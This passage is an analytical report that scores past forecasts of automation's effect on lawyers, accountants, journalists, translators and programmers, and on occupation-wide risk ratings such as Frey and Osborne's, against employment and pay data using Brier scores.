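The law school class of 2024 was 12% larger than any since 2012 and had the highest employment rate in nearly four decades, 2Civility reports. Law firms could already buy language models when these graduates were looking for jobs, though the models were much worse than those of 2026. Courts still hold lawyers accountable for their use of AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *Will AI Replace Lawyers?* (2026), so a firm that drafts a court filing with AI needs a lawyer to check it. The Professions Cloud also expects AI to affect paralegals more than lawyers.

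### Accountants and cheaper calculation

The technology analyst Benedict Evans points out in *Predicting AI job exposure* that the number of American accountants kept rising while companies spent a century automating accounting with calculating machines, mainframes, databases and spreadsheets. Yet anyone who ranked professions in 1970 by how much computers threatened them should have put accountants near the top.

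Forecasts about accountants have often been undated warnings. In a 2011 article quoted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* (2011), Markoff wrote that software was "making its way into" the work of tax accountants. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 94% probability that computers could do accountants' and auditors' jobs. Markoff was describing a trend, and Frey and Osborne were estimating what was technically possible, so neither forecast made a claim about employment. The Susskinds' 2015 forecast about the traditional professions does have a time frame, but it extends to as late as 2045.

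Spreadsheets show why faster calculation need not reduce the number of accountants. In the late 1970s, accountants used VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, to finish one-month projects in a few days, according to Dan Bricklin, who helped create it. If a project went from 20 working days to 3, clients would have had to order nearly seven times as many to keep the same number of accountants busy on them. This is plausible for some kinds of analysis. Evans argues, for example, that if valuing a company from its expected future cash flows takes 30 seconds instead of a week, people will do it far more often. They will also ask for new kinds of analysis that used to cost too much, so today's accountants do different work under the same job title.

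Demand for analysis is one explanation for the rising numbers, but new accounting rules also caused a surge in hiring of certified public accountants, and a larger economy has more businesses that need accounts. Evans does not estimate how much each factor contributed. Together they outweighed the hours that software saved, but cheaper calculation may not have been the main reason for the growth.

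Some of the losses may also appear in the statistics under other job titles. Clerks did much of the routine calculation, and the census categories for them change. "Billing, posting and calculating machine operator" was a separate occupation for about a decade. A forecast that computers would replace people who do sums for a living might look much more accurate if a scorer counted clerks as well as accountants. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that software may replace accountants who mainly prepare tax returns and leave the others unaffected.

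Language models could break this pattern because they can attempt work that spreadsheets left to accountants, such as deciding what to calculate and explaining the result. The first sign would probably be that firms hire fewer junior accountants, although this could also happen because fewer students choose accounting. A fall in total paid hours that offshoring does not explain would be stronger evidence.

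### Journalists and the 90% forecast

At a conference in May 1994, Nicholas Negroponte, the director of the MIT Media Lab, told journalists that in five to ten years "the material you're writing will be written for machines, not people". The remark is in Elon University's collection of early internet predictions. Negroponte meant that stories would carry hidden codes, which a computer in each reader's home would use to choose what to show. He expected machines to take over this part of an editor's job, but people to keep writing the stories. Search engines and social media feeds now do much of this choosing, though on companies' servers and mostly since 2004, when his ten years ended.

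Kristian Hammond, a professor at Northwestern University and co-founder of Narrative Science, predicted that computers would write most news. The company's software turned data such as baseball scores into articles. *News generated by computers* (2011), a blog post dated 8 December, gives the title of his newest post as "Why 90% of news will be computer generated in 15 years", which puts the deadline in December 2026. Four months later, Northwestern Engineering's *Wired Magazine Features Computer Journalism Start-Up Narrative Science* (2012) repeats the forecast as "more than 90 percent" in 15 years, which makes the target slightly harder and moves the deadline to 2027.

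Hammond argued that more data was becoming available and that software was getting better at turning text into data. He also thought news organisations would have to earn their money from many small audiences and could not afford to write for all of them without computers.

Much of what Hammond had in mind was news that nobody was covering. Journalists reported on only about 350 of the 6,000 public companies in the United States, according to Nieman Reports' *The Digital Landscape*. If software wrote about the other 5,650, it would cover 94% of companies without replacing any reporters, so the forecast could come true with no effect on employment. But people were already doing some of this work. Hammond's examples included local crime reports and school sports, and a reader six years out of college commented under the blog post that these were the only newspaper jobs he could get interviews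 for.

The Associated Press began automating its reports on company earnings in the summer of 2014, according to Harvard's *Automation at The Associated Press*. This was an early success for Hammond's idea, in the kind of story where it works best.

Whether Hammond's forecast has come true depends on what counts as news, which he did not specify. The machine-written share could be very high among all articles online, because software can produce enormous numbers of articles that hardly anyone reads, but much lower among the articles that people read or that established newsrooms publish.

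### Scoring the cause separately

Journalism did lose jobs, but mainly because newspapers lost advertising revenue, not because of automation. American newspapers paid their reporters largely out of advertising, and many had a local monopoly on classified advertisements for jobs, cars and houses. As Evans explains, the internet hardly changed what it took to be a good journalist, but it destroyed the business that paid for the work. Advertisers moved to websites that employed no reporters. Newspapers had been cutting staff for years before the Associated Press automated its first earnings report.

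Suppose someone had predicted in 2000 that newspapers would employ far fewer journalists by 2015 because computers would write the news. They would have been right about employment but wrong about the reason, which was the loss of advertising revenue. Someone who judged that forecaster only by the number of jobs might then trust a similar forecast about a profession that faces no such loss.

A scorer should treat the outcome and its cause as separate claims. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that a profession will shrink, and a 50% chance that machines will be the main cause if it does. The probability that it shrinks mainly because of machines is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. If the profession shrinks for another reason, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.04 on the first claim and 0.16 on the combined one. A forecaster who had given the combined claim an 80% chance would score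 0.64 on it.

The timing and pattern of job losses help identify the cause. If software had been the main cause in journalism, losses should have started after it could write usable stories, and should have been worst among reporters who covered subjects such as sports results and company earnings. If lost advertising was the cause, losses should have been worst at papers that depended on classified advertisements, whatever their reporters covered.

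The table applies the earlier rules to the main dated or checkable forecasts, with 90% for an unqualified "will".

| Forecast | Kind of claim | Outcome | Claimed cause | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susskind, 1996: email the main channel between lawyers and clients by 2016 | Changed work | Happened | Right | 0.01 (0.00–0.09) |
| Mitchell, 2011: computers understand "quite a bit" about language by 2021 | Capability | Happened, on a generous reading | None given | 0.01 (0.00–0.09) |
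| Lynch, 2011: fewer people "likely" to work in American law | Employment | More lawyers so far | Partly right: software made review cheaper | Not scored, no deadline |
| The Susskinds, 2015: traditional professions dismantled by 2045 | Disappearance | Open | Open | None yet |
| Negroponte, 1994: stories written for machines by 2004 | Changed work | Disputed | Right, but mostly later | 0.01 if it happened, 0.81 if not |
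| Hammond, 2011: computers write 90% of news by December 2026 | Deployment | Depends on what counts as news | Partly right: software can write from data | 0.01 if it happened, 0.81 if not |

Lynch was right that software would make document review much cheaper, but the number of lawyers still grew. His mistake was to assume that document review was a large part of lawyers' work, which he could have checked against billing records in 2011.

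## Translators and programmers: early failures, then rapid change

For decades, people wrongly predicted that computers would soon translate texts or write programs without expert help. Then, within a few years, machines took over much of the core work in both professions. The number of American translators has begun to fall, while the number of software developers has nearly doubled since 2008.

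### The demonstration of 1954

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed scientists, officials and reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian punched more than sixty sentences onto cards, and the machine printed a translation every six or seven seconds. *Electronic Translation* (1954), a journal report, quotes the Georgetown linguist Leon Dostert as predicting that in "five, perhaps three years", translation by computer in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact". He added that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get out an English one.

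People often retell this as a promise to solve machine translation within five years. Dostert's wording was weaker. He used the phrase "may well", which the earlier conversion rules don't score. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM was firmer, saying in a press report reproduced in Hutchins (1994) that a machine designed specially for translation "should be ready within three to five years". IBM did build such equipment, and a later version entered full service with the US Air Force in February 1964, but people had to edit its output.

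The 1954 program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 Russian stems and endings. Code numbers in the dictionary determined which rule applied. For example, the Russian for "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*, with the words in the opposite order. The entry for *mayor* had the code 110, which made the program look back for a word with the code 21. *Gyeneral* had that code, so the program reversed the two words. Another rule selected between meanings based on the ending that followed a stem, such as *ugl-*, which can belong to the word for "angle" or the word for "coal".

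Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, shows that the designers tailored the program closely to the sentences it would translate. No word had more than two possible translations, and the rules depended only on neighbouring words. The demonstration included no questions, negatives or compound sentences. About twenty sentences dealt with subjects other than chemistry, and their dictionary entries served only this demonstration. Reporters quoted mostly from these sentences. Other researchers were dismissive at the time. Georgetown received money for a full project in 1956, and its team dropped the 1954 method within months.

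### The 1966 report

The American government spent about $20 million on machine translation over ten years, which led to a review by ALPAC, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The committee meant translation that nobody had to edit.

The evidence against early machine translation was good. After eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed editors in 1962, and its edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. In one test, readers of unedited machine translations of Russian physics were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than readers of human translations. The Air Force paid about $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation, while a government service that used freelance translators charged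 $16 per 1,000 English words for better work.

There was also no translator shortage for machines to relieve. About 500 translators were looking for work through the government's employment office in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

The committee also forecast that sudden success was "very unlikely", though it could not rule it out. This was right for at least the next decade. An early but narrow exception was a Canadian system called Météo, which from 1977 translated weather bulletins with little editing.

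Victor Yngve, a researcher at MIT, told the committee that fully automatic translation would one day be possible and economical, but that the date was "anybody's guess." He thought a machine would first have to understand what it was translating. Yngve's forecast has no date, so it can't be scored, but it is closer to what happened than Dostert's.

### Translation learned from examples

Later researchers replaced hand-written rules with systems that learned from existing translations. Statistical systems, including the first version of Google Translate, estimated which phrase in one language most often matched a phrase in another. Neural systems turn a whole sentence into numbers, then produce the translation one word at a time. Attention, a method introduced in 2014, lets the system weigh every word of the original each time it chooses the next word. Google Translate began using neural translation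 in 2016.

Human translators supplied much of the material for training machines to translate. Many use software that stores each original sentence with its translation for reuse, and *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) points out that these stores provided aligned training examples. Researchers developed and tested the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, on translation. According to *AI agents may be worth the hype but not the resources (yet)* (2025), general language models sometimes translate better than specialised neural systems, especially between languages with plenty of training text.

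Dostert's forecast was 57 years too early if Google Translate's neural version counts as the "accomplished fact" he predicted, or perhaps 45 or 50 years too early if rougher translations count.

### Translators' jobs and pay

The number of translators grew quickly while machine translation was poor and for some years after it became useful. The figures below include interpreters, who work with speech or sign language. The figures for 1999 to 2019 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics article on occupations that writers on automation often mention.

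| Year | Employees only | Including the self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 13,600 | |
| 2008 | | 50,900 |
| 2009 | 40,000 | |
| 2019 | | 77,400 |
| 2023 | 51,560 | 78,300 |
| 2024 | | 75,300 |
| 2025 | | 73,900 |

The 2023 figure for employees is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, and Slator, a language-industry publication, reports the broader count for that year. The last two figures come from a Bureau article on its 2024 projections and from the Bureau's *Interpreters and Translators*.

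The 77,400 figure includes self-employed people and the 13,600 figure does not, so comparing them would exaggerate the growth. Counting only employees, the profession almost quadrupled between 1999 and 2023. In the two years since, the total including self-employed people has fallen by about 6%. The self-employed share dropped from 32% to 28%, which means about 4,400 fewer self-employed people and almost no change in the number of employees. Written translation may have lost more jobs than the profession as a whole, since the total also includes sign language interpreters, for whom the Bureau expects demand to grow.

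Official projections for translators have been both too low and too high. The Bureau expected 22% growth from 2008 to 2018, but employment grew 49%. It then expected 20% growth from 2019 to 2029, to 92,900 jobs, but by 2025 there were fewer jobs than in 2019. It now projects 2% growth by 2035. For its 2024 projections, the Bureau assumed that technology would change employment at its historical pace, and it acknowledges that its methods are not designed for rapid change.

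Llanos-Paredes and Frey (2025) tried to isolate the effect of Google Translate by comparing 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when the app came out. Translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. This correlation could be misleading if, for example, a local slump reduced translation work and led people to look for free tools. To deal with such problems, they used an instrumental variable, something that affects how much people use the software but should affect translators' jobs in no other way. They also ran placebo tests, in which they checked for an effect where there shouldn't be one.

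Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) estimates that a slight rise in Google Translate use reduced translators' job growth by 0.71%, or about 28,000 jobs. The profession gained about 27,000 jobs between 2008 and 2023, so it might have grown roughly twice as much without Google Translate. The estimate is uncertain because translators can work for clients anywhere. If a company in Ohio switches to Google Translate, the translator who loses work may live in Texas, and a comparison of local markets would miss that. The study also found less demand for all the foreign-language skills it examined, including Spanish and Chinese.

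The decline is clearer in translators' pay than in their employment. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) reports that translators' pay relative to the average American worker's peaked around 2010, and that their share of employment is almost 20% below its peak. New translation projects on large online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. The newspaper also says that typical translators now earn less than the economy-wide average. But the Bureau's median for translators in 2025 was $60,170, above the $50,980 median for all workers. Both can be true if the newspaper used the economy-wide mean, which very high earners pull up.

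Many agencies now pay translators to correct machine output rather than translate from scratch. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the Financial Times that one agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it made this change. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour. Another translator said that checking a machine's work properly is two or three times harder than translating.

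ALPAC had similarly found in 1966 that editing machine translations took as long as translating, but that people were willing to do it for less per word. Several of the 19 professional translators interviewed for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) worried that the software undermines human checking. Some companies have now stopped paying for human checks, according to the Financial Times, so deployment claims about translation are starting to come true.

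### Programming without programmers, 1954 to 1986

IBM also made a forecast about programming in 1954, when programmers had to write detailed instructions for each model of computer. IBM's first specification for FORTRAN, a language that let them write something close to ordinary formulas, said it should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". FORTRAN did eliminate much of the old kind of coding, because a program called a compiler now produced the detailed instructions. But people called writing FORTRAN "coding" too, and their programs still had bugs.

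The computer scientist David Parnas observed in 1985 that "automatic programming" had always meant programming in a higher-level language than the ones people already had. Each new language did save labour, but people then used "programming" to mean the work that was left.

In the 1960 paper that contains his forecast about machines doing any human work, Simon also wrote that he thought programmers were far more likely to become extinct, as computers learned to program themselves, than to become all-powerful. He was only comparing the chances of two outcomes, though people often read this as a forecast of extinction. Someone who gave programmers a 10% chance of becoming extinct and a 1% chance of becoming all-powerful could have written the same sentence.

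In the early 1980s, a British company sold a program called The Last One, supposedly the last program anyone would need to buy. James Martin, a consultant, argued in *Application Development Without Programmers* (1982) that office workers should build many of their own systems with simpler tools, partly because companies wanted far more software than the available programmers could write. Martin was right about the demand, which helps explain why better tools did not put programmers out of work. Spreadsheets also let millions of people do calculations that would once have needed a programmer.

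Fred Brooks, who had managed one of IBM's largest software projects, made the best-known sceptical forecast in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He correctly predicted that no single development would make programmers ten times as productive by 1996. He argued that the hard part of programming was deciding exactly what the software should do, and that better languages mainly helped with writing it down.

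### Programmers and developers

American statistics separate computer programmers, who mainly write and test code, from software developers, who also design the software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of programmers would fall by 3% from 2008 to 2018. It fell by 41%, from 426,700 to 250,300. Because this figure leaves out software developers, it does not by itself show that the forecasts of the 1980s had finally come true.

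AI is unlikely to explain the fall, because it could hardly write useful programs before 2018. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed the further decline it projected for 2019 to 2029 mostly to offshoring, which was probably also a main cause of the earlier fall. That projection also underestimated the decline. The Bureau expected 193,800 programmers in 2029, but its *Computer Programmers* gives only 121,200 for 2024.

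The Bureau counted about 909,600 software developers, then called software engineers, in 2008. Wagedex's *software developers*, which reproduces official data, gives 1,717,800 for 2025, an increase of 89%. The combined number of programmers and developers grew by about 38%. Some people no longer counted as programmers probably do much the same work under the title of developer, so the combined figure is a better test of whether software work was disappearing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* projects 10% growth from 2025 to 2035 for developers and the people who test their software.

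### Amodei's 90%

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025 that he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months", and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to decide what the software should do and how to design it.

Amodei's forecast was about who writes the code, not how many programmers would have jobs. It was not a claim about deployment either, since programmers could still check every line. He said "I think", which is close to "I expect", so a probability of 70% seems fair. The deadline was 10 September 2025, but he did not say whose code he meant.

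The forecast was wrong for the industry as a whole. Daniotti and colleagues, in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained software to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions that American programmers posted on the website GitHub at the end of 2024. Google said in April 2025 that more than 30% of its new code involved AI suggestions. That share would have had to nearly triple by September to meet the forecast, so the forecast probably failed even at some leading AI laboratories.

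The forecast did better at Anthropic. In October 2025 Amodei said that AI was already writing 90% of the code there and at some of the companies Anthropic worked with. Anthropic sells coding software, so it had a reason to choose a flattering measure, and the choice of measure greatly affects the result. For example, AI would count as having written 90% of the code if it wrote 900 lines of test scripts that a programmer later deleted and the programmer wrote the 100 lines that customers use.

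As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and speeds up their AI research. The Financial Times reports that experienced developers who use coding agents now write little or no code by hand. No official count covers the whole industry. If AI's share of the industry's code has now passed 90%, Amodei's forecast was about a year too early, compared with roughly half a century for Dostert's.

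| Forecast | Kind of claim | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954: computer translation in important areas by 1959 | Capability | Did not happen | Not scored, "may well" |
| Hurd, 1954: special translating machine by 1959 | Capability | Disputed, since its output needed editing | 0.09 if it happened, 0.49 if not |
| Simon, 1960: programmers more likely extinct than all-powerful | Disappearance | Neither happened | Not scored, a comparison only |
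| ALPAC, 1966: quick success "very unlikely" | Capability, denied | Correct | 0.09 or lower |
| Brooks, 1986: no single tenfold improvement by 1996 | Capability, denied | Correct | 0.01 (0.00–0.09) |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of Anthropic's code by September | Changed work | Happened, by his own account | 0.09 (0.02–0.20) |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of the industry's code by September | Changed work | Did not happen | 0.49 (0.30–0.72) |

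### Junior developers

Young developers have fared worse than the total suggests. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. By July 2025, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was almost 20% below its late 2022 peak, while employment of older developers had held up. AI could explain this if it does the routine coding that companies used to give to beginners but still needs an experienced person to direct it.

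The timing also fits other causes. Interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. From 2022, American companies had to spread their tax deductions for software development over several years, a rule that Congress reversed for domestic work in July 2025. The decline began around the time ChatGPT appeared, when AI could complete a few lines of code but not do most of a beginner's job.

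Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly addressed these objections by comparing workers within the same company. This removes the effect of high interest rates if they make a company cut all its staff equally, but not if the company stops hiring beginners first, as companies under pressure often do. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found no measurable effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in eleven Danish occupations, including software development, though their data ended in 2024, before coding agents became good.

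Later hiring data could help distinguish between these explanations. If the tax rule was the main cause, American companies should have hired more beginners after July 2025. If AI was the main cause, the gap between younger and older developers should have kept growing as the agents improved, including in countries that never had the tax rule.

### What could have signalled the change

By 2004, forecasts about machine translation had been wrong for fifty years. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of success in the next trial after such a run: (successes + 1) / (trials + 2). If each decade counts as one trial, five failures give a 1 in 7 chance, or about 14%, of success in the following decade. Ten failures would still give about 8%. The failures were a good reason to doubt anyone who was certain of success by 2014, but they did not show that translators were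 safe from automation.

The reasons early translation systems failed were more informative than the number of failures. Linguists had to write rules by hand, and rules that worked for one set of sentences failed on others. Statistical and neural systems avoided this problem and improved as researchers gave them more text and computing power, so the failures of the 1950s and 1960s became much less useful for predicting later progress.

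Regular tests would also have helped, provided someone other than the developers chose the material. The 1954 demonstration looked impressive because the designers had chosen the sentences. The 1966 committee had better measures, including how well people understood unedited output and how long editing took. Anyone who repeated those tests every few years could have seen the gap between machines and translators closing.

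Programming had such a test in SWE-bench, which measures how well models fix real bugs in existing software. When researchers introduced it in October 2023, the best model solved about 2% of the problems. By February 2025, the month before Amodei's forecast, a model solved more than 60% of a subset that people had checked for fairness. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, but a rise this large was still good evidence that models were improving quickly.

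None of these tests would have shown what would happen to jobs. For translators, the first warning came around 2010, when their pay began to fall behind other workers', about a decade before their numbers fell. Beginning programmers had much less warning. A student who chose computer science in 2021, when companies were hiring heavily, would have graduated in 2025 into a market with far fewer jobs for young developers.

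## Forecasts covering many occupations at once

A forecast about a single profession is little evidence of whether the forecaster's method works. Some researchers have used one method to rate the automation risk of hundreds of occupations, so others can check whether the occupations rated most at risk did worse than the rest.

### How Frey and Osborne rated 702 occupations

The best-known ratings come from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013). The paper used O\*NET, an American government database that describes the tasks in each occupation and the abilities it needs. It matched these descriptions with employment figures, which left 702 occupations covering about 97% of American jobs.

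Frey and Osborne first labelled 70 occupations by hand, with help from machine learning researchers. They chose occupations they felt sure about, read the O\*NET description of each, and asked whether the latest computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks, assuming enough data was available. They labelled 37 automatable, including accountants, cashiers and taxi drivers, and 33 not automatable, including doctors, lawyers and waiters.

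They then picked nine O\*NET ratings of job features they expected to hold automation back. Three were about handling objects and working in cramped spaces, two were about creativity, and four were about dealing with people, such as persuasion and caring for others.

A classifier, which is a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples, learned how the nine ratings related to the 70 labels. For each occupation it calculated a number f, which was higher the more the occupation resembled those labelled automatable, and turned it into a probability:

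P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives 50%, an f of 2 gives 88% and an f of −2 gives 12%. The classifier also let the effect of one rating depend on the others, so dexterity, for example, could matter more in some kinds of job than in others.

Frey and Osborne checked their model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and testing it on the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled non-automatable, the model gave the first a higher probability of automation about 89% of the time. The labels therefore followed a consistent pattern, though they could still have been consistently wrong.

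Finally, Frey and Osborne ran the classifier on all 702 occupations, including the 70 already labelled. Some results differed from the labels. Surveyors, for example, had been labelled automatable, but the classifier gave them only a 38% probability of automation. Frey and Osborne called a probability of 70% or more high risk, and occupations in that group accounted for 47% of American jobs in 2010. Another 19% of jobs were at medium risk and 33% at low risk.

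Frey and Osborne's classifier rated most professions as low risk. Physicians and surgeons got 0.4%, lawyers 3.5% and reporters 11%, but accountants got 94%. The high-risk group consisted mainly of transport, office, factory, sales and service workers. Frey and Osborne wrote in the same paper that the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable", but the classifier gave applications developers only 4.2%.

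### From "potentially automatable" to lost jobs

Frey and Osborne described the high-risk jobs as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". This is a claim about technical capability, because they left out wages, the cost of equipment, regulation and public resistance, and wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. The words "potentially" and "perhaps" also make it impossible to score under the earlier conversion rules. Elsewhere Frey and Osborne were less careful. They suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, and expected machines to replace workers in high-probability occupations "relatively soon".

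The 47% is easy to misread even as a claim about capability, because it counts every job in each occupation whose probability of being automatable is above the cut-off. Suppose ten occupations of equal size each have a 72% probability. All ten are high risk, so the headline figure would be 100%, although the expected number of automatable occupations is only about seven.

The BBC turned the ratings into an online tool, "Will a robot take your job?", which had 1.3 million views on its first day, according to the University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*. The Bank of England's chief economist used the same method to estimate that up to 80 million American jobs were at risk. In October 2019, a moderator in a Democratic presidential debate cited another study when saying that "about a quarter of American jobs could be lost to automation"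 within ten years, according to Hanson's *Automation* (2019).

Some researchers also read the 47% as a forecast of job losses. In a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel treats it as a prediction that the total number of jobs would fall by 47% over 20 years. On that reading, the forecast is failing badly. The number of US jobs instead rose from 147.7 million in 2013 to 170.0 million in 2024, so about 92 million would have to disappear by 2033 for the forecast to come true.

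### Problems with the labels and the cut-off

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, trace most of the method's problems to the 70 occupations labelled by hand. Accountants, for example, were labelled automatable, but they interview staff, advise managers and design accounting systems, and it is hard to see how equipment available in 2013 could have done all of that. The labelling also assumed that enough data was available, which left out the work of gathering it. Yet 12 of the 13 professional and technical occupations that Frey and Osborne labelled automatable had average or higher ratings for gathering information.

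Frey and Osborne's results also contradict the theory behind them. They argued that machines would struggle with work that needs dexterity or takes place in cramped spaces, yet occupations with more of this work tended to get higher probabilities of automation.

The choice of cut-off also matters a great deal, and Frey and Osborne had no particular reason to choose 70%. Coelli and Borland, who leave out self-employed people, calculate that 48% of workers are in occupations rated at 70% or more. A cut-off of 50% would raise this to 64%, and one of 90% would lower it to 31%.

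Another objection, made by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), is that machines usually take over tasks, not whole occupations. People with the same job title may also do different tasks. In the paper's estimate, which used survey data on what individual workers do, only 9% of American jobs were at high risk. But Coelli and Borland think most of the difference from the 47% arose because the survey sorted workers into just 39 broad occupations, which hid the contrasts between more specific ones. The 9% is therefore not a reliable correction of the 47%.

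### Employment from 2013 to 2018

Coelli and Borland then compared the ratings with changes in employment in 701 of the occupations between 2013 and 2018, giving more weight to larger occupations. Because Frey and Osborne had not forecast employment, the test was lenient and checked only whether occupations with higher ratings grew more slowly.

| Comparison | Difference in growth, percentage points | Standard error | Variation explained |
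|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk occupations against all others | −3.5 | 2.4 | 1.2% |
| Probability of 100% against 0% | −6.6 | 2.4 | 2.4% |
| The same, after accounting for type of work | −2.7 | 2.9 | 8.4% |
| Routine office and sales work against professional work, without the ratings | −10.7 | 2.4 | 8.2% |

High-risk occupations grew by 7.4% in five years, against 10.9% for the others, a gap that could be due to chance. The full range of probabilities predicted growth better than the high-risk category did. Occupations with a probability of automation near 100% grew by about 6%, compared with 13% for those near zero, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

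But most of this came from a distinction many economists have drawn since 2003, which classifies work by whether it is routine and whether it is mainly mental or manual. Routine office and sales work grew by about 1% between 2013 and 2018, while the other three groups grew by 11% or 12%. Once Coelli and Borland accounted for these groups, the ratings added almost nothing. A forecaster in 2013 who expected routine office work to stagnate would have done about as well as one who used the 702 probabilities.

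Some individual ratings were far off. Personal care aides, who help old and disabled people at home, were in the high-risk group, but their number rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

Five years is a short time in which to test a forecast for "a decade or two". Coelli and Borland found similar results when they started from 2010, but both periods ended before language models could do much office work.

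### Two decades of reported automation

Employment is only an indirect measure of automation. Scholl and Hanson (2019) measured it more directly in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, using 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 American occupations were between 1999 and 2019.

Scholl and Hanson first tried to explain which jobs were more automated. Pay, employment and two published ratings of vulnerability to automation together accounted for about 15% of the variation. Twenty-five ordinary job features from O\*NET accounted for about 55%, and adding the vulnerability ratings to these explained little more. The best single predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work.

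If a new kind of automation had begun, the kinds of jobs being automated should have changed. Scholl and Hanson found no such change over the 20 years, and no significant rise in the average level of automation. Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, lose pay or employment. In May 2025, Hanson added a note to his *No Recent Automation Revolution* reporting that five more years of data make little difference.

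People's standards for what counts as automated may have changed, which would weaken this evidence. Someone who called a shop till with a barcode scanner "highly automated" in 1999 might call the same till "slightly automated" in 2019. Scholl and Hanson acknowledge that if this happened, automation may have increased greatly without appearing in their data.

In *Predicting Job Automation* (2024), Sampson compared O\*NET's 2011 and 2023 ratings of 397 occupations, in which people score how automated a job is from 1 to 5. The score fell in 61% of the occupations and rose in 38%. It is hard to believe that most of these jobs became less automated. The occupations with the highest scores in 2011 tended to fall most. Random error may explain part of this, since a typical score came from only about 30 people, and a score that is too high by chance will usually be lower the next time.

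### Exposure scores and unemployment

Newer ratings usually measure exposure, which is how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. The economist David Autor considers exposure "not a very useful term", according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs*, because it can affect jobs in opposite ways. Technology made it easier to become a taxi driver, so the number of drivers rose by 249% between 2000 and 2020 while their wages stagnated. Software took over the simplest part of proofreading, leaving fewer people doing more specialised work at higher wages. A high exposure score would have been right for both occupations, but nobody could have predicted from it which would grow.

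Frank, Ahn and Moro tested the scores against unemployment in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2025), using records from state unemployment insurance offices for 2010 to 2020. They found that no single exposure score predicted which occupations would have more unemployment, but a combination of several did. Each score may capture part of the risk, but a combination also has more freedom to fit the data, so the best test would be to fix the formula now and apply it to later years. The data also end before the language models that people now worry about.

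More recently, the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found employment losses among young software developers, while Humlum and Vestergaard found no measurable effect in Denmark. If the losses fall mainly on beginners, a comparison of whole occupations could easily miss them. Unemployment figures could also miss them, because in many places people who have never had a job can't claim unemployment insurance.

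### Handel's 27 endangered occupations

Handel collected 27 occupations used as examples of jobs under threat in widely cited books and papers on automation. He compared employment in these occupations with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections. He had figures for 2008 to 2018 for all of them except public relations specialists.

Together these occupations grew by 7.5%, from 31.2 million jobs to 33.5 million, close to the 7.8% the Bureau had projected. That accuracy was partly luck. The Bureau had expected total American employment to grow by 10.1%, but it grew by only 6.6%. So the Bureau had expected these occupations to grow more slowly than the rest of the economy, and they grew slightly faster.

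Handel also separated the occupations that earlier computers had already affected, such as cashiers and ticket agents, from those that only newer AI and robots seemed likely to threaten, such as lorry drivers and cleaners. Employment grew by 2.7% in the first group and 13.9% in the second. If AI and robots had begun to destroy jobs by 2018, employment growth in the second group should have been weak.

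The accurate total hides large errors for individual occupations.

| Occupation | Projected, 2008–18 | Actual | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% | "Do not call" registers and caller ID |
| Ticket and reservation agents | +8% | −21% | Booking websites |
| Surgeons, except eye surgeons | +17% | −30% | Unclear, but probably not robots |
| Freight and warehouse labourers | −1% | +27% | Online shopping |
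| Fast food and counter workers | +14% | +30% | Unclear |
| Customer service representatives | +18% | +32% | Unclear |

Across the 26 occupations, the average error was about 15 percentage points in either direction. The errors cancelled out in the total because some of the largest occupations employed more people than projected. For example, in 2018 there were about 655,000 more freight and warehouse labourers than the Bureau had expected, and about 353,000 fewer retail salespeople.

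Four of the 26 occupations shrank by at least a quarter: telemarketers, surgeons, programmers and journalists. The Bureau had not projected a fall of even 12% for any of them. But the writers on automation don't deserve much credit either, since the main causes seem to have been call-blocking for telemarketers, offshoring for programmers and lost advertising for journalists. The fall in surgeons is unexplained.

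### How often occupations shrink quickly

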